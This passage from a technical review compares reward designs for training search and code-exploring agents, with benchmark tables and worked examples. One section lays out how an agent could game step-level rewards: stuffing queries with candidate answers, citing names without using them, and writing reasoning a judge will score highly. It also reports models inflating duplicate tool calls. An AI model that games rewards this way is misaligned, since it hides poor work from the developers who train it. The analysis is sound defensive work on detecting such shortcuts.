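| Bamboogle | 48.8% (3.10) | 49.6% (1.02) | 47.2% (2.23) |
| Average | 50.2% (2.94) | 48.7% (0.97) | 49.8% (2.19) |

On average, SAAS made 56% fewer searches than HiPRAG and scored 1.1 points lower. It scored below HiPRAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Searching less probably explains little of the largest gap, 8.2 points on Natural Questions, because the outcome-only agent searched more than HiPRAG there and scored barely higher than SAAS.

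The outcome-only column gives a better estimate of how much performance SAAS lost by searching less. SAAS scored 4.0 points lower than the outcome-only agent on HotpotQA, 3.3 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 lower on MuSiQue, all of which require the agent to combine several facts. It also trailed on HotpotQA and MuSiQue at the two smaller model sizes, so the losses on those two benchmarks are unlikely to be due to chance. On TriviaQA, where the model can often recall the single fact it needs, SAAS matched the outcome-only agent with a quarter of the searches.

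The size of the saving over HiPRAG is less certain, because other researchers measured a different search count for it. Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent averaged 1.39 searches on six of these seven sets, whereas Tang and colleagues' counts average 2.14 on the same six.

The price of a search determines whether searching less is worth the lost accuracy. On HotpotQA, the outcome-only agent made 2.06 more searches per question than SAAS and scored 4.0 points higher, a gain of about 1.9 points per extra search. SAAS's penalty of 0.05 is equivalent to 5 points, so skipping those searches was the better choice under its reward. A user who values a correct answer at more than about 50 times the price of a search would do better on these questions with the outcome-only agent or a smaller penalty.

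## Rewarding individual search steps

SAAS penalises an agent for making more searches than it needed, but it gives a search that finds the decisive fact the same credit as one that finds nothing. Step-level rewards are meant to distinguish the two by scoring what each search contributed. In controlled comparisons, they have mostly raised accuracy by about one to four percentage points over outcome-only training. There is much less evidence that they make an agent search less.

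### Good searches in failed attempts

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) describes an agent that has to name an actor in the film *An Annapolis Story* who was born on February 15, 1914. The agent correctly guesses Kevin McCarthy and searches for his birth date, but the results describe a politician of the same name, so the attempt fails. Adding the word "actor" to the query would have brought up the right man. If other attempts at the question succeed, outcome-only training discourages the correct guess as strongly as the careless query.

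If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from any of them. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions that combine several facts. In 40.7% of groups, all the attempts earned the same reward for their answers. The attempts were all correct in 23.5% of groups, all wrong in 14.3%, and equally close to the right answer in the remaining 2.9%.

A flat bonus for every search would only encourage more searching, so the trainer needs some evidence of what each search achieved.

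### Checking results against a known answer

The simplest evidence is whether the retrieved text contains the answer. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train an agent that answers questions in the course of a conversation:

overlap reward = the best match between any one search's results and the correct answer

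For short answers, the match is 1 if the retrieved passages contain the answer and 0 if they don't. For long answers, it is F1, a measure of how many words two texts share. The trainer adds half of this reward to the score for the final answer, so an attempt that retrieves the answer but doesn't use it still gets some credit. But this credit goes to the whole attempt, so every search in it receives the same advantage.

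With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the overlap reward to outcome-only training raised F1 from 37.0 to 39.5 on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations with short answers. On INSCIT, where answers are longer, F1 rose from 9.1 to 24.3, but a judge model's rating rose only from 50.7 to 60.3. F1 depends heavily on answer length, so some of the F1 gain may reflect a change in how the agent writes.

StepSearch, a 2025 method, scores each search separately. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward as the increase in how well the retrieved documents cover a set of gold documents, minus a penalty for retrieving redundant ones. StepSearch measures coverage by how similar the wording of the two sets is. A second query that returns mostly the same pages adds no coverage and incurs the penalty, which would discourage the repeated searches that Ning and colleagues found in search logs. Rewards for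 locating code similarly compare what the agent finds with known targets.

SmartSearch gives each query a score of 1 or 0. To score 1, a query must return few documents that the agent has already seen, and a small judge model must find that it was necessary and that its results contain the expected information. The scores then adjust the reward for the whole attempt:

correct answer: reward = max(1 − γ × number of low-scoring queries, lower limit)

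wrong answer: reward = min(γ × number of high-scoring queries, upper limit)

Here γ is a small fixed amount per query. An agent that answers correctly gets the most reward when it wastes no queries, and one that answers wrongly still gets some reward for its good queries. In the McCarthy example, the agent would get credit for a useful search for the film's cast even though the attempt failed.

Using these query scores as a reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's average rate of exactly correct answers on four benchmarks only slightly, from 34.8% with ordinary GRPO to 35.8%. The average reached 37.5% when Wen and colleagues also had a model rewrite low-scoring queries during training and let the agent continue from the rewritten version. The scores helped more when used earlier, to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning. Keeping only trajectories in which every query scored 1 raised the average from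 28.7% to 31.7%, with 60% of the training data.

### Measuring progress towards the answer

A search can be useful without returning the answer itself. OASES therefore measures whether each search improves the model's ability to answer. Before the first search and after each one, the same model writes a provisional answer from the information collected so far. The trainer compares it with the correct answer, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain from search t is the change in this score:

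g_t = γ_t − γ_(t−1)

OASES uses γ_t for the score after search t, whereas SmartSearch used γ for a fixed amount. The step reward is α × g_t, where α is normally 0.5, and the final answer earns its own reward as usual. Suppose the model's scores are 0.2 before searching and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after three searches.

| Search | Score before | Score after | Gain | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
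| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The second search gets neither a reward nor a penalty. It may still get a negative advantage, because OASES uses proximal policy optimization, which compares rewards with a second model's predictions. The gains always add up to the last score minus the first, here 0.7, so spreading the same progress over more searches doesn't increase the total. If a misleading page lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, that search loses 0.2, and a later search can regain it.

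Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the date of birth of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*. The correct answer is April 14, 1955. Before searching, the model guessed April 20, 1962, and scored a third because the month was right. The first search identified the director as Don Roos, and the model then guessed April 14, 1950, which scored two thirds. The second search found the full date. Each search raised the score by a third, but the first did so because the model happened to guess the right day. If the model had kept its original guess, the first search would have earned nothing, even though the second search depended on the name it found.

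The method also relies on the model writing good provisional answers. In another example, a model trained only to search found that the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used as a reception room, and its final answer was correct. When asked for a provisional answer from the same evidence, it copied an unrelated number from an example in its prompt, so every search in that attempt would have had a gain of zero. OASES therefore also trains the model on its provisional answers, which the table calls joint training. All results are F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

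| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Step rewards, scored by the agent without joint training | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Step rewards, scored by GPT-4o | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
| Joint training without step rewards | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Full OASES | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

Without joint training, step rewards lowered the scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, even when a stronger model wrote the provisional answers. The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is doubtful, because the full method scored 58.1 there in the paper's main results, almost the same as outcome-only training. The fully trained agent averaged 2.76 provisional answers per question, one of them before any search, which implies about 1.8 searches. There is no matching figure for the outcome-only agent, so we can't tell whether OASES changed how much the agent searched.

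Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, avoid provisional answers by measuring distance in a graph. For each training question they build a network of the people, places and other entities that connect the question to its answer. An entity v that is d(v) links from the answer is worth 2^(−d(v)), so the answer itself is worth 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.5. A step's reward is the sum of these values for two groups of entities:

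step reward = entities retrieved for the first time + entities cited for the first time

An entity is cited when the agent mentions it in its reasoning after having seen it in a search result. The training method, called SAPO, standardises the rewards within an attempt and limits each score to between −1 and 1. It then adjusts the usual advantage:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × |outcome advantage| × step score

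Their example question is where the director of *Inception* was born, and the answer is London. Suppose one of the agent's searches returns only the film's genre, which is three links from London. The table omits the film and uses the outcome advantages from the earlier group of eight attempts, 0.775 for a success and −1.291 for a failure.

| Step | New entities | Reward | Step score | Advantage if the attempt succeeds | Advantage if it fails |
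|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves "science fiction" | 0.125 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −1.94 |
| 2 | Retrieves Christopher Nolan | 0.5 | −0.54 | 0.56 | −1.64 |
| 3 | Cites Nolan, retrieves London | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.16 | −0.65 |
| 4 | Cites London and answers | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | −1.02 |

The search that found London gets three times as much credit as the genre search in a successful attempt and a third as much blame in a failed one. But SAPO never changes the sign of the advantage, so even the best search in a failed attempt becomes less likely. When all the attempts in a group earn the same outcome reward, as in the uniform groups in the ARBOR data, the outcome advantage is zero and the step scores have no effect.

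Correct attempts tended to get closer to the answer. After four steps, they had come within an average of 0.54 links of it, compared with 2.56 for incorrect attempts. With Qwen3-8B, SAPO beat GRPO by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on four benchmarks, though the 0.9-point gain on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, amounts to one question out of 103. Each result comes from a single run.

The gain was far larger with a 30-billion-parameter model tested beyond its training context. With 128,000 tokens, twice the training limit, the model scored 42.8% on BrowseComp after SAPO and 14.9% after GRPO. With 64,000 tokens, the scores were 37.3% and 34.2%. Most of the gap at 128,000 tokens therefore comes from the drop in the GRPO agent's score at the longer context.

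### Judging how the agent searched

ARBOR does not require a known path to the answer. A language model compares more and less successful attempts at the same question and writes criteria based on what distinguished them, such as targeting one attribute precisely or stopping once the evidence was sufficient. ARBOR keeps a criterion only if it gives different attempts different scores and those scores correlate with correct answers. It combines the remaining criteria into general ones that apply to any question, and removes these when they stop being informative.

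During training, a judge model compares pairs of attempts under two of these criteria at a time. An attempt's score is its average result, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The total reward is:

reward = F1 of the answer + 0.1 × (attempt's score − group's average score)

ARBOR also shrinks negative adjustments, to avoid punishing an attempt just for being less good than the others. Like the overlap reward, it scores whole attempts, so it can't score individual searches.

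Because the judge's score has a weight of only 0.1, it matters little when some answers are right and others wrong. When all the answers are wrong, it can determine which failed attempts training favours, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, as it did with the fixed search penalty on hard questions.

The criteria reduced the share of uniform groups from 40.7% to 23.4% with Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, as rated by a language model, was higher than with GRPO by 4.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.2 for the 8-billion and 2.0 for the 14-billion. The rate of exact matches rose by only 1.5 to 2.0 points. The model that rated the answers was also the judge during training, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues found the same trend with a different rater. When they discarded each criterion after a single question instead of reusing it, accuracy was 1.0 to 2.7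 points lower.

SSPO, from Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, uses the agent itself as the judge. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads short pieces of evidence that support the correct answer. It also learns which wrong answer the agent gave. The trainer then calculates how probable each of the agent's steps is for the teacher and for the agent. In a failed attempt with a negative advantage, it multiplies the penalty for a step by:

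weight = min(agent's probability / teacher's probability, 1 + ε)

If the teacher assigns a step twice the probability that the agent does, the penalty halves. If it assigns a lower probability, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by ε. Successful attempts keep their ordinary advantage. A step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the teacher assigns each token in a 200-token step a probability 1% higher than the agent does, the whole step is 7.3 times as probable under the teacher, and the penalty falls by 86%.

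The teacher has already seen the evidence and barely needs to search, so training the agent to imitate it directly can discourage searching. In a test on 50 questions, the model averaged 17.7 turns without the evidence and 3.5 with it. On a BrowseComp subset, the agent averaged 36.1 turns and 12.8% accuracy with GRPO, and 30.9 turns and 11.8% accuracy with direct imitation. With SSPO, it averaged 37.5 turns and 14.5% accuracy after the same amount of training.

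The weights did favour focused searching. In one failed attempt to identify an employee of a consultancy, a single query about one candidate received a reduced penalty, while a step with four overlapping queries received a larger one. The steps the teacher preferred contained fewer queries on average.

### What the comparisons show

A fair test of a step-level reward compares it with outcome-only training from the same starting checkpoint. Comparing the finished agent with its supervised version mixes the effect of the step reward with the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole. For example, in *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on search trajectories, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from 4.7% to 15.3% on BrowseComp and from 17.0% to 29.2% on the Chinese version. These gains don't show how much any particular reward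 term contributed.

The comparisons below are closer to a fair test. The SAPO row for the larger model uses the 64,000-token limit it trained with.

| Reward added | Model | Test and measure | Outcome-only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Qwen2.5-7B | TopiOCQA, F1 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| SmartSearch query scores | Qwen2.5-3B | Four benchmarks, exact match | 34.8% | 35.8% |
| OASES | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, F1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
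| SAPO | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-ZH, accuracy | 19.7% | 22.2% |
| SAPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp, accuracy | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| ARBOR | Qwen3-8B | Four benchmarks, accuracy | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| SSPO | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp, accuracy | 13.6% | 15.7% |

Only SSPO's main results include turn counts for both its own agent and the GRPO agent. SSPO's agent averaged 39.4 turns on BrowseComp, compared with 38.0 for GRPO, and 20.5 compared with 20.0 across three benchmarks, so it became more accurate without searching less. SAPO's larger model used about half as many tokens as the GRPO version on BrowseComp-ZH (24,900 against 48,300), but this was at the 128,000-token limit, where the GRPO agent performed badly. Token counts also include reasoning, so they don't establish that SAPO's model made fewer searches.

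### The case for outcome-only training

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that researchers have blamed the outcome-only reward for a problem caused by too few attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is:

P = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, P is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Quadrupling the group is therefore enough to make the task usually provide a training signal, without any new reward. Easier tasks need far fewer attempts. A task with a 1% success rate needs about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of mixed results, and a task the agent never solves gives no signal at any group size.

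Large groups are only one of the conditions in their training method, CANOPY.

| Condition | Problem it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Large groups, sized from a trial run on the hardest tasks | Most hard tasks produce only failures |
| Hard tasks stay in the training set | The signal runs out once the agent masters the easy ones |
| No separate length limit on each turn | Training cuts off long attempts that recover from errors |
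| One update per batch of new attempts | The model learns from behaviour it no longer shows |
| A light penalty for moving away from the original model | Repeating a small set of tasks narrows what the agent tries |
| Equal weight for every token the model writes | Long attempts count for less |
| Reward only for passing every test | Partial credit leads the agent in the wrong direction |

Pu and colleagues also give the trained agent more room to work when they test it. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday applications, this approach raised Qwen3-14B's success rate by more than 50 points to 86.9%, the top score on the public leaderboard in February 2026. The model reached 67.6% on a harder set of AppWorld tasks. The same principles raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points.

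These results show that outcome-only training can teach a small model long tasks. They don't rule out further gains from step-level rewards, because the leaderboard entries use different models and harnesses. AppWorld and SWE-bench also provide tests and an environment that a developer can run repeatedly. For a research agent, 32 attempts with dozens of live searches each could be expensive, whereas SAPO lengthened each training step by about 1% and SSPO by about 5%, not counting the preparation of graphs or evidence.

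The argument also concerns only success, since a larger group still gives the agent no reason to prefer the shorter of two successful attempts. A developer could compare the two approaches by training one agent with larger groups and another with step rewards, using equal computing budgets, and counting searches as well as correct answers.

### How agents can exploit step-level rewards

A step-level reward is useful only while a higher score means a better search. If an agent can raise its score without searching better, training will teach it to do so.

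Overlap is the easiest measure to exploit. An agent could put a dozen possible answers into its queries and retrieve pages that mention all of them. Short answers such as a year may also appear on irrelevant pages by chance. Because Mo and colleagues take the best match from any search, another search can raise the reward but never lower it. StepSearch's penalty discourages repetition, but it could also teach an agent not to check a fact against a similar page. SmartSearch's test for new documents has the same problem. SmartSearch also rewards failed attempts, which gives an agent that expects to fail a reason to keep issuing good-looking queries until it reaches the limit.

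With OASES, repeating a search can't raise the total reward, but credit can go to the wrong action. The provisional answer draws on the agent's reasoning as well as the search results, so if the agent works out the answer and then makes a pointless search, that search gets credit for the gain. Scoring the provisional answer before and after adding the search results would separate the contribution of the reasoning from that of the results.

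SAPO rewards every new entity near the answer, so a broad query that returns many names can score higher than a precise one. The citation reward could encourage an agent to list names from the results in its reasoning without using them. Each entity counts only once in each role, which limits the benefit. Errors in the graph are another risk. Deleting 10% of the entities from the training graphs lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-ZH from 22.2% to 19.4%, slightly below GRPO.

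An ARBOR agent could learn to describe its search in terms that the judge scores highly, such as by writing that it has cross-checked its evidence. Removing criteria that no longer correlate with correct answers should eventually counter this, but when every attempt in a group fails, there is no correct answer to reveal the judge's errors. An agent trained with SSPO has less to gain, because SSPO's weights can't turn a penalty into a reward. It could still reduce its penalties by writing steps to which the teacher assigns high probability, including leaps to a conclusion that only someone with the evidence would make.

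A developer can watch for all of these by plotting the step reward alongside accuracy on held-out questions. If the step reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls, the agent has probably found a shortcut. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring steps should then show what the shortcut is.

### Matching the reward to the task

The choice of reward depends largely on what the developer knows about each training question. If the main aim is to reduce searching, none of these rewards replaces an explicit penalty for unneeded searches, such as the one in SAAS.

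| Reward | Suitable tasks | Data and models required |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the answer | Questions whose answer appears in the text of a source | Correct answers |
| StepSearch | Questions with a known set of supporting documents | Gold documents, sub-questions and example queries |
| SmartSearch | Agents that often word queries badly or repeat them | Correct answers and a trained model to score and rewrite queries |
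| OASES | Short factual questions that need a few searches | Correct answers and extra training on provisional answers |
| SAPO | Long searches through linked facts with one definite answer | An accurate graph for every question |
| ARBOR | Questions on which all attempts often succeed or all fail | Correct answers and a capable judge model throughout training |
| SSPO | Long web searches that often fail | Correct answers and about five pieces of evidence per question |
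| Outcome-only with large groups | Coding and other tasks with reliable tests and cheap attempts | Tests, and a model that sometimes succeeds |

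## Training a separate model to find relevant code

For a bug that someone has already fixed, the accepted patch identifies the files and lines that had to change. Several groups have used these patches as labels to train one model, the explorer, solely for finding code. A second model, the solver, queries the explorer, receives a short list of files or line ranges, and writes the fix. The explorer may open thirty files to produce a list of three, but the solver's context doesn't have to hold all thirty. The reward applies to the list, so it limits what reaches the solver more than it limits what the explorer reads.

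### How much searching there is to delegate

Cognition released an early explorer, SWE-grep, in October 2025. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context. "First turn" probably covers everything up to the agent's first reply to the user. Cognition published this figure to launch a product that addresses the problem, and didn't give a sample size or specify whether the share refers to time or tokens.

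*FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much GPT-5.4 explored during its attempts at 300 bug-fixing tasks in the mini-SWE-agent harness. Reading and searching took up 56% of the turns with a tool call and 46.5% of the tokens. The median attempt included 15.5 exploratory calls over six turns before the first edit. These figures show how much work an explorer could take over, but not how much of it was unnecessary.

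### SWE-grep's reward and limits

Cognition scores SWE-grep's list against files and line ranges that it labelled as relevant for real queries. The reward is the average of a score for files and a score for lines. Each combines precision (P) and recall (R), as defined for the gold context, into one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, the two count equally, and the score is called F1. Cognition uses β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight. For the table-export bug with three gold files, the explorer could return any of these lists:

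| List | Precision | Recall | F1 | F_0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gold file | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two gold files | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| All three gold files and three others | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The complete list with three irrelevant files scores higher than the single correct file under F1 but lower under F_0.5, even though the single file leaves out two thirds of what the task requires. Pan and colleagues justify using F_0.5 by saying that irrelevant code harmed the solver more than missing code did, because the solver could usually recover missing code with a few more searches. They give no figures for that comparison.

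SWE-grep has four turns and can make up to eight tool calls in each. The last turn is for its answer, so it can make at most 24 searches and reads. Raising the number of parallel calls from four to eight allowed Cognition to cut the turns from six to four without losing accuracy. This shortened the wait but increased the total number of calls allowed.

The number of calls also rose during training, although the model was not rewarded for making them. Small models quickly learned to make the maximum number of parallel calls, including some duplicates. A duplicate call does not change the list, so it does not lower the reward. In response, Cognition scaled each attempt's advantage by its average number of calls per turn, to teach the model to use a small number of calls well first.

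On a random subset of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the same number with SWE-grep as without it, in much less time. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, which runs SWE-grep at more than 650 tokens per second, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the time saved doesn't show that Sonnet and SWE-grep together read less than Sonnet alone. Cognition still uses SWE-grep in its products, according to Devin's *Fast Context* documentation page.

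### Three more explorers

FastContext, from Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a different system from Cognition's Fast Context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,954 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 400 tasks. The reward adds the model's F1 score for files to its F1 score for lines, counting the lines that the accepted patch changed as correct. The model also gets a small bonus if its largest batch of parallel calls contains four to six calls, and a penalty for larger batches or malformed lists.

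*CodeGrep* uses F_0.5 for files alone. Its labels include the files in the accepted patch and others that earlier agents found useful. To find the others, the researchers searched 67,074 recorded attempts for files that an agent had opened and then reasoned about. A judge model removed the irrelevant ones but kept a file whenever its verdict was unclear. These labels can include context that a patch leaves out, but also some files that the earlier agents read unnecessarily.

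*CodeScout* rewards its model with the sum of its F1 scores for files, modules (mainly classes) and functions, up to a maximum of 3. The 14-billion-parameter version often used up its turns without submitting a list, which made training collapse, so *CodeScout* added a reward of 1 for finishing on exactly the fourth and last turn. This fixed the problem, but a model that has found everything by its second turn now gets a higher reward if it keeps searching until the fourth.

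The table shows what happened when different solvers used these explorers. The token figures cover the solver only.

| Explorer | Solver and benchmark | Tasks solved | Solver's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastContext, 4B | GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.7% → 74.7% | 26% fewer |
| FastContext, 4B | GPT-5.4, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 46.0% → 48.5% | 14% fewer |
| CodeGrep, 14B | Qwen3-30B, SWE-bench Verified | 25.8% → 27.0% | 15% fewer on tasks solved both ways |
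| CodeScout, 14B | Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 13.4% → 17.2% | 17% fewer input tokens |
| CodeScout, 14B | Qwen3-Coder-30B, SWE-bench Verified | 45.2% → 46.0% | 5% fewer input tokens |

The gains in success are mostly small. CodeGrep's gain was six tasks out of 500, and FastContext's on SWE-bench Pro was five out of 200. FastContext's results are more convincing taken together, because success rose with all three solvers on both benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

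The solver fixed 129 bugs without CodeGrep's list and 135 with it, but only 96 of them were the same. With the list, it fixed 39 bugs that it had missed without it, and missed 33 that it had fixed. Some results would change in any repeat run, so the list didn't necessarily cause those 33 failures, and the net gain of six could easily be chance.

### Where the savings come from

Much of FastContext's token savings comes from keeping the search out of the solver's context, which doesn't require a specially trained model. When GPT-5.4 acted as its own explorer in a separate conversation, the solver used 17% fewer tokens on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14% fewer on SWE-bench Pro. The solver also completed 51.5% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, more than it did with the trained explorer.

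Reinforcement learning on the small explorer raised the success rate by about two points over the fine-tuned checkpoint, averaged across the six combinations of solver and bug-fixing benchmark. The solver used more tokens in three of the combinations and fewer in the other three, though one of those decreases was negligible.

Part of the saving may also come from the instructions given to the solver, GPT-5.4, which were to read at most 80 lines at a time and never reread a passage. A fair baseline would be a solver working alone under the same rules.

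The explorer's own reading reduces the saving further. In the SWE-bench Multilingual run with GPT-5.4, the solver called the explorer 162 times, and the explorer used 22.58 million tokens, or about 75,000 per task. The solver's average fell by 119,000 tokens per task, from 457,000 to 338,000. That is a 26% reduction for the solver alone, but only about 10% when both models are counted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that the cost still fell by 24%, from $282 to $213, because the small model's tokens are much cheaper. An evaluator who looked only at the solver's log would miss the reading done by the explorer, so the explorer's calls should be counted too, and listed separately.

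### How precise the list has to be

*CodeGrep* tested whether a list has to reach a certain precision before it helps. It gave one solver lists from BM25, which ranks files by shared keywords, from Jina, which compares meanings, and from three versions of its own explorer.

| Source of the list | Precision | Recall | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
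| BM25 | 0.375 | 0.386 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 0.468 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 2 | 0.589 | 0.483 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 1 | 0.641 | 0.486 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 3 | 0.677 | 0.435 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

*CodeGrep* concludes from the results for BM25, Jina and version 3 that retrieval starts to help at a precision somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. The evidence that a poor list wastes the solver's effort is fairly good. The solver used 38.6% more tokens with BM25's list than without it on the 94 tasks it fixed both ways.

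The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Version 1 was more precise than version 2 and Jina but saved almost no tokens, while the other two each saved about 7%. The precision figures also come from a separate internal test set, so they may not apply to the lists the solver received. A cleaner test would replace a set share of each task's correct files with plausible but irrelevant ones, keeping the list length fixed.

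More accurate lists don't always reduce the solver's token use either. *CodeScout* also tested the solvers with the exact locations from the accepted patch. The larger solver's success rate rose to 52.0%, and it used 15% fewer input tokens than with no list. The smaller solver's success rate reached 19.6%, but it used more tokens than with CodeScout's less accurate list (328,000 against 284,000), perhaps because knowing the right places gave it more to work on. Exact locations reveal part of the solution, so these results overstate what an explorer could achieve.

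The three versions of CodeGrep differ in their rewards, which shows how easily a reward meant to limit calls can do something else. Version 1 reduced the reward when an attempt averaged more than four calls per turn. Version 2 left the reward alone and multiplied the advantage by:

scale = √(min(calls per turn / 4, 1))

An attempt with eight calls per turn has a scale of 1. An attempt with one call per turn has a scale of 0.5, so it affects training half as much, whether it succeeds or fails. *CodeGrep* attributes version 2's more stable training to scaling the advantage instead of the reward. However, the first rule penalised many calls, and the switch to giving less weight to attempts with few calls could also explain the added stability.

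Version 3 kept the second rule but dropped the score for line ranges, because the solver's editing tool couldn't use line ranges. Dropping the score also shortened the explorer's search, which settled at about 2.1 turns per attempt, compared with about 2.6 for the other two versions.

### Why a smaller model searched more

The same reward can lengthen or shorten an explorer's search, depending on the model's initial skill. In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained explorers with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their system, RepoNavigator, has a single tool that jumps from a name in the code to its definition. Half of the reward is an F1 score for the locations the explorer lists, and the other half is the share of its tool calls that work.

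The number of successful calls also rose during training, so the agents don't seem to have raised that share by making only a few safe calls. Total turns stayed level or rose, most clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model. The two larger models needed fewer, more precise calls to find the code. Zhang, Duan and colleagues show these changes in a chart without giving the numbers. They attribute the small model's longer searches to its weaker command of the tool at the start.

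The added turns were probably useful. The small model's precision for functions rose from 17.5% to 30.3% and its recall from 15.9% to 26.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained only three to four points on each. Allowing more calls also generally improved results, both before and after training. Similarly, research agents that searched too little at first learned to search more.

RepoNavigator's searches are easier than most because the prompt names a file and function to start from, which SWE-bench normally leaves out. Reinforcement learning had little effect on repairs. A separate repair system fixed 14.74% of the bugs with lists the 14-billion-parameter model made before this training, and 15.03% with lists it made afterwards, a difference of one or two tasks.

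### What the reward can and can't limit

Rewarding an explorer for listing relevant files discourages it from padding the list, while an outcome-only reward doesn't. But only the limits on turns and calls restrain it from opening files that it doesn't list, unless the developer adds a penalty for that.

The method also requires labels, which a patch can't provide for a question such as how a program handles logins, because answering it changes no code. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) trains an agent on such questions by having a judge model compare the agent's answer with a reference answer written by Claude Code. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's rating of the answer with rewards for intermediate steps. Without labelled files, neither method can check directly whether a file the agent opened was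 relevant.

Even for bugs, patches are incomplete labels. An explorer trained only on them loses reward for listing a helpful test or a function's callers, so it may learn to return the places to edit without the code needed to understand them. *CodeScout* also excludes tasks whose patches create or delete files, and FastContext's labels leave out newly created files.

### When the list leaves out a file

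A solver can often recover from an incomplete list. CodeGrep's final version found fewer than half of the relevant files on average, yet the solver did at least as well with its list as without one. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a small scouting model that found all the gold files in only 24.8% of 266 tasks. Its average recall was almost the same on tasks the system solved (0.575) as on those it didn't (0.552). Both results fit Cognition's view that solvers can find missing code themselves.

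The solver may wrongly treat the explorer's list as complete. Suppose the explorer returns only `export.py` for the table-export bug, but the fix also requires changes to `table.py` and `io/writer.py`. A solver working alone might have followed the data through all three files, but a solver given the list may edit only `export.py` and stop once a narrow test passes.

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) found this behaviour in a test on hardware designs. When the researchers gave Claude Code the names of the files in each accepted patch, it solved 120 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 113 of the 197 it had previously solved. One reason was that a list of files doesn't show how those files connect to others, so the agent fixed the listed file and ignored the code before and after it in the chain. The paper gives other reasons, including that the list encouraged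 needless edits.

Agents also miss files when they work without an explorer. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests 28 agents on large software changes, attributes more failures to locating code than to any other stage. In nearly all of these failures, the agent changed some of the right files but missed others. An explorer trained to favour precision could make this worse if the solver stops looking for files the explorer left out.

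It is therefore hard to decide how much the solver should trust the list, because a solver that distrusts it will repeat the explorer's reading, and one that trusts it too much may fix only part of the bug. FastContext's instructions tell GPT-5.4 to trust the list, avoid repeating broad searches, and ask the explorer again if something seems to be missing. In one task, on the website generator Hugo, the explorer returned a list with many irrelevant files. The solver kept checking the repository itself, and its reading and search commands rose from 83 to 170. It fixed the bug but used 76% more tokens than when it worked alone.

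To measure the harm from a missing file, an evaluator could run the solver on the same tasks with a complete list of gold files, with the same list minus one file chosen at random, and with no list. If the solver completes fewer tasks with the incomplete list than with none, the list is misleading it. The evaluator could then repeat the test after telling the solver that the list may be incomplete. If its success rate recovers, it was relying on the list too much. The evaluator could also count how many more files the solver opens after the warning, to measure how much reading the added caution requires.

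## When agents should ask clarifying questions

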